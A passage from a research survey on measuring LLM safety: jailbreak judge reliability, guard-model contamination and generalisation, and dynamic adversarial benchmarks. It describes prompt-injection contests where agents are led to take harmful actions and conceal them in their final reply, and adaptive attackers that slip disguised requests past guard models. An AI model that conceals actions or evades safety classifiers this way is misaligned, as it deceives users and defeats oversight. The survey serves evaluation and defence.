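Even at temperature 0, some models changed their verdicts between runs. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of them and GPT-4o 3.1%. These changes hardly affected the overall comparison between target models, since changes in one direction largely cancelled those in the other. But they do limit agreement with fixed labels. When two runs give different verdicts on an item, at least one must disagree with the label, so an evaluator that changes 3.1% of its verdicts cannot average more than about 98.4% agreement across the two runs. JADES reached 98.5% with GPT-4o as the judging model, but it gives GPT-4o smaller and simpler tasks, on which the model's verdicts may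 be steadier.

The more recent *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It introduces software that makes test items by editing responses, sometimes preserving their meaning and sometimes changing it. In preliminary experiments, none of the four judging models tested was reliable across all four benchmarks, and changes in formatting or length alone could cause errors.

### Why the results differ so much

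Several of these studies tested HarmBench's classifier, which makes it possible to hold the evaluator fixed and compare the samples.

| Responses | Share harmful | Classifier's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (Gao) | 45% | 90% |
| JailbreakQR (Mu) | About 53% | 88% |
| JailbreakBench's labelled set (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 83% |
| The same responses in the least favourable style | 50% | 75% |
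| Flagged replies to unaltered requests, Gemma-27B (Schwinn and colleagues) | 50% | 58% |
| Flagged replies to unaltered requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 45% |

The share of harmful responses cannot explain this decline, because it is about half in every row. The classifier does best on the set its developers used and worst on responses that another evaluator had already flagged. The last two rows differ only in the target model, and the classifier scored 13 points lower on Llama's replies.

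Prevalence matters more for JailMeter-Eva, where only 22% of the responses are successful jailbreaks, and for attacks that researchers try many times but that rarely succeed.

Definitions of harm differ too. Suppose the magicians' chatbot willingly explains the coin trick in detail, but the method would never work. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would call this harmful, because they judged whether the model tried to comply, not whether its information was correct. Chu and colleagues would call it a failed jailbreak, because they ask whether the answer would help the attacker.

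Rewriting an evaluator's instructions may not be enough to make it apply a different definition of safety. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judging models adapt to different definitions and describes the models as having rigid prior views. It also points out that researchers rarely test these models beyond measuring their agreement with humans on simple static benchmarks.

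The judging model can matter as much as the procedure around it. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents 11,100 human-labelled responses from 12 attack methods, including unaltered requests, and 11 target-model configurations. In the paper's evaluator, one copy of a model argues that the response is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides. Agreement with the human labels is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The same debate procedure scored 0.52 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.73 with Qwen3-14B, while a single prompt to GPT-4o scored 0.76.

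GPT-4o may have had an advantage because Lin and colleagues used its scores, along with a DeepSeek model's, to decide which human labels to check again. The checkers could not see the scores, but the procedure was more likely to correct a human mistake when GPT-4o disagreed with it than when GPT-4o had made the same mistake.

Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of −0.01 on this set, no better than chance. On the 100 responses that Eiras and colleagues used, it agreed with people 92% of the time, equivalent to a kappa of 0.84. The requests in the two sets come from overlapping sources, but the newer set has more recent target models and a wider range of attacks. Eiras and colleagues also warn that some guard models may have trained on the older responses or similar ones, since JailbreakBench had already published them. Another possible reason for the gap is that Llama Guard was trained to recognise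 categories of hazardous content, which is a different task from deciding whether a jailbreak worked. The way the researchers presented the responses to the model could also explain a score this close to zero.

### How much room the published sets have left

Researchers need to run several strong evaluators on a labelled set to find out whether it is saturated. Mu did this for JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva, and neither looks fully saturated. JADES made 31 errors on one and 16 on the other, and the weaker evaluators did much worse.

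The leaders are harder to separate. On JailbreakQR, JADES made 11 fewer errors than StrongREJECT's rubric. Chance would produce a gap at least that large 24% of the time if the two shared no errors, but only 0.1% of the time if StrongREJECT also made every error that JADES made. Mu does not report how many errors they shared, so the size of JADES's lead is uncertain, even though JADES came first on both sets.

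JailbreakBench's labelled set may be closer to saturation. WildGuard scored 93% and Llama Guard 3 scored 92% on the 100 responses that Eiras and colleagues used, a difference of one response. A larger sample might separate them, but if either model had seen the responses in training, the ranking would be weak evidence of how well they would classify new ones.

The other results do not show whether a published set is saturated. Gao's three chat models were too weak to show how high a strong evaluator could score on HarmBench's validation set. Schwinn and colleagues selected responses that are difficult for existing evaluators, so low scores were likely. They used the labels to build two new test sets, ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest. The work of Schwinn and colleagues and of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant is more useful for judging whether an evaluator that scores high on an old set would also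 score high on other responses.

JADES's original 98.5% is the clearest case of a score near the ceiling, but it depends on reducing the labels to yes or no. When JADES used the annotators' three original categories, its agreement with them fell to 86.3%. It matched their labels on 143 of the 145 failures and 133 of the 138 partial successes, but on only 69 of the 117 full successes, rating the other 48 as partial. Chu and colleagues think JADES was stricter than the annotators about small errors and gaps, so some of those 48 may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake. Either way, scoring the existing responses in three categories could still show differences between evaluators that the yes-or-no score hides.

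## Guard models on published and unpublished prompts

In one study, a guard model scored 91% on prompts from public datasets and 34% on new ones. Training on the public prompts could explain the gap, but the new prompts were also of a different kind, probably harder, and far more often harmful. Direct evidence of contamination is weaker. The developers of another guard model found that up to 27% of a test set overlapped their training data, but removing the overlapping items barely changed the model's scores.

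### A drop of 57 points

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: JailbreakBench, two collections of known jailbreaks, and a set of ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Most place a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a security review, and avoid openly harmful wording.

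The paper compares the two groups of prompts for nine of the ten models. The last column shows the results recalculated without the harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 35 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
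| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Chance does not explain the largest drop. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 42%, far below its 91% on the published prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, and the interval for its change runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 15, so it may not have dropped at all.

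### How many of the prompts are harmful

Of the 145 new prompts, Young labels 135 harmful, or 93%. The public group has about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, so only 62% are harmful. (Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but the counts in the error analysis match the stated total.)

Accuracy depends heavily on this mix. A guard model that had learned nothing from either group and labeled every prompt safe would score 38.5% on the public group and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of almost 32 points.

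A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts in each group. Young gives each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts, published and new combined, which narrows each drop to a range when combined with the other figures. The exact value depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts the model got right. WildGuard's range is wider because its published figures are slightly inconsistent. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop nearly disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either group. Qwen3Guard still drops from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

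### What else changed

Even the corrected drops have several possible causes. Contamination and adaptive overfitting would both inflate the public scores. But a guard model might also do worse on the unpublished prompts because it had rarely seen requests in a professional setting, or because subtle requests are harder for any model, as the fresh ImageNet photographs may have been harder than the originals. Young accepts that the data can't prove contamination.

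Some of the labels are also debatable. One "harmful" prompt asks how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. In another, a customer wants a late refund because a grandmother has died. The paper also has a category of boundary cases, including a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. In the error analysis, 88% of the verdicts on that category are harmful prompts wrongly allowed, so Young must have labelled most of it harmful. Annotators agreed closely on the new labels (a kappa of 0.89), but they may have shared a broad definition of harm. A guard model that allowed these prompts might be following a narrower policy.

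### What the differences between models add

All the models judged the same prompts, so comparing their drops can show something the average drop doesn't. Qwen3Guard beat Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by six points on the public prompts but lost by 13 on the new ones, where it got 49 right and Granite got 68. Difficulty that affected both models equally would not reverse their order. If the two models' successes were independent, chance would produce a gap of at least 13 points on the new prompts only about 3% of the time, and less often if they tended to catch the same prompts.

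This could mean that Qwen3Guard's public score was more inflated than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B's. It could also mean that Granite-Guardian flags more borderline requests, since it was slightly more likely to misjudge harmless prompts (12% against 9%).

The size of a drop is a poor guide to which guard model generalises best, because a model that catches only a fifth of harmful public prompts can't drop by 57 points. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely, because their drops were the smallest. But both caught only about half of the harmful prompts and misjudged more than a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

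### Test items in the training data

Contamination is plausible because other developers have trained guard models on Young's largest public source of harmful prompts, a collection of 2022–2023 jailbreaks. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *ExpGuard* partly on prompts from it, and Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) added it to the training data for an early version of the model in *GuardNet*. Neither model is among Young's ten, and most developers don't publish enough for outsiders to check for contamination.

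Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report the most detailed check in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which covers a small guard model they developed for Russian and English. They compared their test items with all 736,803 texts in the training corpus, looking for exact copies and long runs of shared words. They then removed overlapping items from the tests and scored the model again.

| Test set | Items overlapping training data | Score before removal | Score after removal |
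|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | 27.1% | Recall 0.999 | Changed by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.8229 | F1 0.8230 |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall 0.806 | Recall 0.784 |

For Aegis-2.0, one cut removed 199 exact matches. A much stricter cut removed nearly 400 prompts and lowered F1 to 0.809. Even the S-Eval change is ambiguous, because the filtering removed a whole category of attacks that the model almost always caught.

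Overlap can therefore be common and still add little to a score. But the check can't recognise translations or disguised copies, and the items left in a test may still resemble the training data. The Russian result is nearly uninformative because the model missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so removing items could hardly change its recall. Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating that figure as an independent measure of generalisation.

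They also held back 156 Russian dialogues and scored them once, after the model was final. The model missed 9.0% of the attacks, a lower rate than on either of the two development sets reported with it. But it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on the development sets. A test of harmful prompts alone would have shown no loss. The safe replies were role-play continuations of jailbreak attempts, which are an unusual type of text, and that may explain this drop too.

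Two other developers found little overlap between their training and test data. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model for AI agents, reports that at least 99.7% of test instructions had no close match in the training data. Retraining the model without examples that used tools similar to those in the tests did not systematically lower its scores. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no ten-word passage from its tests in its training data.

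### Large drops without leaked items

Classifiers can lose a lot of accuracy on new datasets even when no test item has leaked. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets. On unseen prompts from the same datasets, the classifiers scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. For each of six datasets with official test splits, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points.

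One likely reason for the gap is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim that these dataset cues cause the whole gap, because removing some of them hardly changed the results.

Young's public prompts are structured similarly, with about 700 of the 800 harmful ones taken from collections of jailbreaks and all 500 harmless ones from ordinary conversations. A guard model could do well on them by learning what a typical jailbreak looks like, then fail on a harmful request that looks like an ordinary question. This would be a real weakness, but removing test items from the training data would not fix it.

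The loss isn't always large. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on one group of datasets and tested them on another. The best, based on the small language model DeBERTa, detected 96.3% of malicious prompts from the familiar datasets and 91.0% from the unfamiliar ones. A simpler classifier based on individual words fell from 61.8% to 39.6%.

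Zizzo and colleagues' results for Granite Guardian 3.0 show how the choice of measure can exaggerate a loss. On the second group of datasets, the model's recall rose from 91.6% to 94.4%, but its F1 score fell from 0.911 to 0.560. The share of malicious prompts was also lower, at 3.5% instead of 16%, which would have reduced F1 to about 0.755 even if the model's error rates had stayed the same. The rest of the fall came from false positives, which rose from about 1.9% to 5.2% of harmless prompts. Zizzo and colleagues did not train this model, so the second group of datasets may not have been new to it.

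### The same guard model on other new prompts

WildGuard lost at least 35 points on Young's harmful prompts, but its score barely changed on a different new set from Choi and colleagues. They built 2,275 test items around technical terms from finance, medicine and law. WildGuard's F1 score for prompts was 84.4 on these items, compared with an average of 84.2 on six public benchmarks. Other models' scores changed more between the public benchmarks and the new set. Aegis-Guard-Defensive rose from 75.5 to 82.9, Llama Guard 3 fell from 78.9 to 71.1, and ShieldGemma fell from 68.4 to 17.3.

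These comparisons aren't matched for difficulty either, and F1 depends on the share of harmful items. The new set may be relatively clear-cut, because Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of three language models put it in the same category. People with banking experience checked only the finance labels. Still, WildGuard's two results show that a drop depends on the new prompts as well as the guard model, so a single drop can't measure how inflated the public score was.

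Training on prompts similar to the test items also raises scores. Choi and colleagues' own guard model scored 93.3 on the new set, but 85.3 when they left the specialist prompts out of its training data. The same process had produced those prompts and the test items, so the 8-point gain came from familiarity with the type of prompt and did not require copied items.

A guard model's results can differ between subjects by as much as Young's drops. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples based on more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, then tested 19 guard models on them. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the unsafe examples in cybersecurity but 3.4% of those based on the EU's data protection law. WildGuard's recall ranged from 50.3% for code to 90.2% for data protection. All these examples come from one benchmark,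 so the differences can't be due to some prompts being published and others not.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A guard model's confidence is also a poor indicator of when it is likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated guard model is right on 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tend to be overconfident and are badly calibrated under attack.

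*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on formats absent from their training data, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. For every public guard model tested, confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 points on average in at least one new format. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers could therefore miss many mistakes.

Pham and colleagues then retrained a small version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats. Its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points across three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats and fell by only 0.35 points on standard ones. Much of its weakness on the unfamiliar formats evidently came from a lack of suitable training.

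### A design that separates the causes

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, came closer to isolating the effect of publication, though for language models and not guard models. They wrote new questions for part of TruthfulQA, the benchmark on common misconceptions, basing them on the original questions and using no language models. They then checked that the two sets matched:

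- Three language models trained before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets.
- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- People asked to pick the new question out of three succeeded 31.3% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%.
- A statistical comparison of the questions' meanings found no significant difference.

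With difficulty and type held roughly constant, some of the 20 models tested still scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions, and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the sets are identical, and the margin of error for two of the older models was 7 to 8 points. The design also can't separate contamination from adaptive overfitting.

A version for guard models would start with new prompts written to the original instructions. People who didn't know which prompts were new would label both sets and rate how explicit each request was, so that researchers could match them for difficulty. Researchers would then test guard models released before and after the public set. Suppose the results were as follows:

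| | Public prompts | Matched new prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model released before the public set | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Guard model released after it | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

The older model can't have trained on the public prompts, so its 4-point drop estimates the remaining difference in difficulty. The other 8 points estimate the effect of publication, provided the difference in difficulty affects both models equally. If the two models' errors were independent, detecting an 8-point effect with 80% probability would require about 630 prompts in each set, over four times as many as Young wrote.

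Adding a set of subtler prompts, labelled by the same rules, would let evaluators measure the effect of prompt type separately. OpenAI's split between familiar and held-out attackers addresses a related question, but both halves were new. To separate contamination from adaptive overfitting, developers would have to retrain the guard model without the overlapping items and see how much of the 8 points disappeared.

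Suitable older guard models may be hard to find. The original Llama Guard dates from 2023, before JailbreakBench, but Young's community version of it caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts. A model that misses nearly all harmful prompts can't show whether two sets of them are equally difficult. Haimes and colleagues had a similar problem with their older language models, so they gave the models worked examples and several guesses per question to raise their scores.

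## How dynamic adversarial benchmarks work

A set of new prompts, like the matched set just described, loses its value once developers have seen it. A dynamic adversarial benchmark tries to replace its items before that happens. Suppose the magicians' society pays its members every month to find new requests that make the chatbot reveal a trick. Other members check that each reply gives the trick away, and the society decides which requests to publish and when to drop the old ones. The designs below all use some part of this process, but differ in whether people or models write the items, which system the writers work against, who labels the results, what is published and when items are dropped.

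### Rounds of human writers

An early version of the loop ran on Dynabench, an open web platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues presented in *Dynabench* (2021). In each round, people tried to write texts that the current model would misclassify but another person would label correctly. The writers saw the model's answer at once, and other people checked the texts that had fooled it. Researchers could then train a better model on the new texts and use it in the next round. The team planned to publish all the data in anonymized form.

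One of the first four tasks was detecting hate speech, which is close to what a safety evaluator does. The team trained its first model on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements, then hired and trained analysts to write content that the model would misclassify. After each of four rounds, the team retrained the model on the original data plus everything the analysts had written so far. A round therefore stops being a fair test of a model once that model has been trained on it.

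The main score is the share of the writers' attempts that fool the model. In an earlier project on logical inference, which Dynabench continued, that share fell below 10% for crowd workers in the later rounds. In a related project on question answering, each valid item took longer to write when the model was stronger. New items therefore take more work to produce as models improve. They can also be much harder than the old ones. Models that scored over 90% on two standard inference sets could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of the inference project, partly because the writers had chosen items that fooled similar models.

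*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises related objections. The items depend on the model the writers faced, a large number of them may overemphasise rare cases, and writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on the model in a fourth inference round by using two models with different architectures.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed the loop mathematically. In their version, developers fit a model to the current data with an error rate of at most ε, writers find the cases it gets wrong, and the organiser mixes those cases into the next round's data. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error rate of order ε², provided the starting data closely resemble the real cases. If ε is 5%, that is 0.25%, ignoring constants. The error rate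 is not guaranteed to fall further with more rounds, because later models can get cases wrong that earlier ones got right. Running several loops and combining their results can reduce the error rate to order ε³, but is much more complicated to organise.

Those results concern training, but Shirali and colleagues also show that wrong labels are a problem for any set built from failures. Suppose people label 10,000 responses and get 2% of them wrong, independently of the evaluator's errors. An evaluator that is also wrong on 2% will disagree with the labels on about 392 responses, and the human label will be wrong in half of those cases. A better evaluator, wrong on only 0.5%, will disagree on about 248, and the human label will be wrong in 80% of them. Human errors make up a larger share of an evaluator's apparent failures as the evaluator improves, so Dynabench's second check is most necessary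 when evaluators are close to perfect accuracy.

### Contests with prize money

Gray Swan, the security company whose attacks OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, pays members of the public to break AI models in contests called arenas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which the organisers added submissions to open benchmarks and live leaderboards. In each scenario of the more recent Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, an AI agent works on an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and the contestant controls one piece of text that the agent will read. The contestant succeeds if the agent takes a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, doesn't reveal this in its final reply.

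*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week round with $40,000 in prizes. The organisers built 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of these attempts succeeded. The site hid the models' names so that contestants couldn't single out a particular company.

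Labelling relies less on a safety evaluator here than in most jailbreak tests. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action. In 34, a judging model also rates the agent's final reply, and every rating must exceed 7 out of 10 for the attack to count. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack worked, excluding four from a preliminary wave. Because many people kept trying, even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them.

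Contestants could choose which model and scenario to attack, so these rates partly reflect where they put their effort. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the ranking was largely stable during the contest, but a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Contestants could also see the agent's whole conversation in advance, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

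After the contest, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. Some attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the selected attacks were collected against the less robust models, so a strong model can do well on the set and still be vulnerable to the kind of attack that breaks its closest rivals.

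The organisers published the test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government AI institutes received everything. Limiting publication reduces misuse, but developers can train on the attacks they receive, which may later appear in a test.

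Dziemian and colleagues planned to renew the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Gray Swan has held rounds at least that often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. However, OpenAI tested Astra on a selection of attacks from the first-quarter and April rounds. When the system card appeared in September, those attacks were at least four months old and three newer rounds had taken place. Astra's result therefore measures resistance to attacks written against earlier models. Only a live round can show how easily contestants would find new attacks that work on Astra.

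### Models as item writers

Models can write new items for every system tested, and much faster than people can. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an attacking model turns safety guidelines into test prompts, reads the target model's answers and revises the prompts. An extra step detects when the revisions become repetitive and changes their direction. The test ends when a jailbreak succeeds. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to eight models, including Mistral-7B, GPT-4 and Gemini, in ten areas such as misinformation, violence and hate speech, and found distinct patterns of behaviour.

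Each target model takes a different test under this design, so a gap between two scores may come from a difference in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue for a measure that adjusts for difficulty and counts both attack and defence. The attacking model also judges the answers. If it wrongly classes a jailbreak as successful, the search stops and the benchmark records that error as the result.

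*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the writing of attacks from the final test. Its system collects attack strategies from public sources and generates variations on them. It tries each candidate on a small open model and keeps those that succeed often enough. Qi and colleagues grew this pool from 50 strategies to 200, then froze it before testing on HarmBench and AdvBench, whose questions they had kept out of the earlier stages.

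During the final test, the attacker had up to 60 tries at each request and could adapt to the target's responses. GPT-4o rated the responses of chat models from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. An attack on a guard model succeeded if the guard model labelled the prompt safe and GPT-4o confirmed that it still made the original harmful request. These are the results on HarmBench:

| Target | Attack success rate | Average tries | Average harm score (0 to 1) |
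|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.7% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.7% | 18.4 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.0% | 15.9 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2% | 28.2 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99.7% | 2.7 | Not applicable |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 99.2% | 3.7 | Not applicable |

A model can score near the ceiling on a static benchmark and still fail against an adaptive attacker. Qwen3Guard's recall on the fixed HarmBench prompts was 98.2%, but the attacker got a disguised version of nearly every request past it, usually within a few tries.

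The success rates for chat models may be too high. The harm score in the last column applies StrongREJECT's rubric to the response that ended each attack. For GPT-5.5, the successful responses averaged at most about 0.57, although GPT-4o gave them all its top rating of 5. Some were probably vague or only partly useful. Allowing 60 tries also gives GPT-4o more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rated 2% of harmless responses a 5, independently each time, an attacker with 60 tries that got only harmless responses would still record a success on about 70% of requests.

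Adaptation mattered more than the number of strategies. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, strategies picked at random from a fixed pool of 200 succeeded on 25.2% of requests, while DARWIN succeeded on 78.2%. A static list of attacks can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

Qi and colleagues also used the loop to train a guard model, with the attacker adapting to each new version. The guard model's recall averaged 95.0% across nine public sets, compared with 89.6% when they trained it on a fixed collection of attacks. On types of attack left out of training, the attacker's success rate fell from 54% against an early version to 26% against the final one, so the training evidently generalized to unfamiliar attacks, though only partly.

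The code, the guard model and the final pool of strategies are public. Other developers can now train against that pool, so its value as a test will decline unless someone keeps adding to it.

### Withstanding every attempt

OpenAI runs similar loops privately. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it began testing with simulated users in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user responds to what the target model writes, so each conversation can take a different course. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), these tests helped improve safety in areas where earlier tests were saturated.

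The new tests check every response in a conversation, whereas the older ones checked only the last. The score is the share of the model's responses that comply with policy. This catches failures in the middle of a conversation, but averaging over responses can make them look rare. If a model gave 20 responses in each conversation and one was always unsafe, it would fail in every conversation and still score 95%.

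For jailbreaks, OpenAI replaced its StrongREJECT-based test before the launch of GPT-5.4. The new attackers can probe a model and change their approach over several turns. The scoring rule is also much stricter. Given a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. If each attempt independently has a probability p of succeeding, then:

worst-case success rate = (1 − p)ⁿ

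A model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand all 50 attempts in a series only 61% of the time. Two models with similar scores on single attempts can therefore have clearly different scores over many attempts, which delays saturation.

Real attempts are not independent. If 1% of requests always led to a jailbreak and the rest never did, the model would score 99% however many attempts the attacker made. Reporting the score for different values of n, as OpenAI does, helps show whether failures are spread across many requests or limited to a few. The grader also wrongly marks more attempts as successful when there are more attempts, as in DARWIN's test.

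OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with multi-turn attackers that were quite different from those in its training, and regards the improvement over earlier models as promising evidence that robustness generalises. This is better evidence than some of the older tests could provide. OpenAI took its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 from the same data as the training examples, and acknowledged that they didn't measure how well the model would handle new attacks. However, outsiders can't repeat the new tests, because the system cards report only the scores and not the attackers or the conversations.

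### New versions with undisclosed attacks

MLCommons updates its jailbreak benchmark by releasing a new version. In v1.0, from October 2026, the attacks do not adapt to the system under test. Testers send each harmful request to the system unchanged, then send versions altered with known jailbreak methods. They took the methods from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and tried different settings on a separate set of prompts to find the most effective ones.

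The benchmark has 264 original requests, called seeds, with 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. To choose them, Maple and colleagues ran a public set of about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems. They kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two systems, according to their evaluator, and ranked those by how many systems had responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 of the top 75 in each category. Most systems handled the chosen requests safely, so an attack had room to raise the unsafe rate. Because of this selection, the unsafe rate without an attack doesn't estimate how often the systems fail on harmful requests in general.

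The eight systems tested are all open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads. MLCommons can control what happens to the data when it tests such models, and so keep its prompts private. Its main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the share of safe responses under attack:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

Across the 11 attacks that Maple and colleagues analysed, the rate of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table shows the overall result and four of the categories.

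| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

On unaltered requests, the models were safest on violent crimes, with only 3 unsafe responses out of 192, but their safety fell most in that category under attack. The attacks also narrowed the gap between the safest and least safe of the 11 categories from about 19 points to 8.

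A small gap does not mean that a model is safe. A model whose rate of unsafe responses rises from 20% to 22% under attack has a smaller gap than one whose rate rises from 1% to 9%, but it gives harmful help more often both with and without the attacks. The gap measures how much damage the attacks do, so readers also need the unsafe rates and the evaluator's error rates, which are high enough that Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

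To choose and check its evaluator, MLCommons had people label 859 responses from 12 systems, based on 15 seeds and 10 attacks. The set doesn't include two attacks that were added to the benchmark later. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the responses and agreed closely on which were unsafe, while the rest had one labeller each. The evaluator gives one rating for whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and another for whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the highest rating on either scale.

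MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, each system's overall results and the averages for each hazard and type of attack. It withholds the specific attacks, the altered prompts, the code and the evaluator's component models, so that developers can't tune their systems to them. Authorised reviewers can examine the full records. Version 1.1 is due to use more attacks and more human labels. It is also due to take its seeds from a private set of prompts, which would make the benchmark harder to train on.

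### Sets built from evaluators' mistakes

Most of these designs test target models and rely on an evaluator to judge the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduced JudgeStressTest to test the evaluators themselves. Schwinn and colleagues started with a balanced set of human-labelled responses and kept the 971 that at most one of four evaluators had labelled correctly.

Low scores on this set are partly a result of how the items were selected. The filter kept only items that at most one of the four evaluators judged correctly, so their average score can't exceed 25%. If each evaluator had tossed a coin, they would average 20% on the items that passed the filter, even though those items would be no harder than any others. If they tossed their coins again on the same items, they would average 50%.

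Schwinn and colleagues used a leave-one-out test to check whether the items are hard for an evaluator that had no part in choosing them. They held out each of the four evaluators in turn and selected items using only the other three. On items that the other three all got wrong, accuracy fell for three of the four held-out evaluators, from 54%, 59% and 51% to 17%, 30% and 23%. If the evaluators' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. On items that exactly one of the others got right, all four held-out evaluators scored between 34% and 45%.

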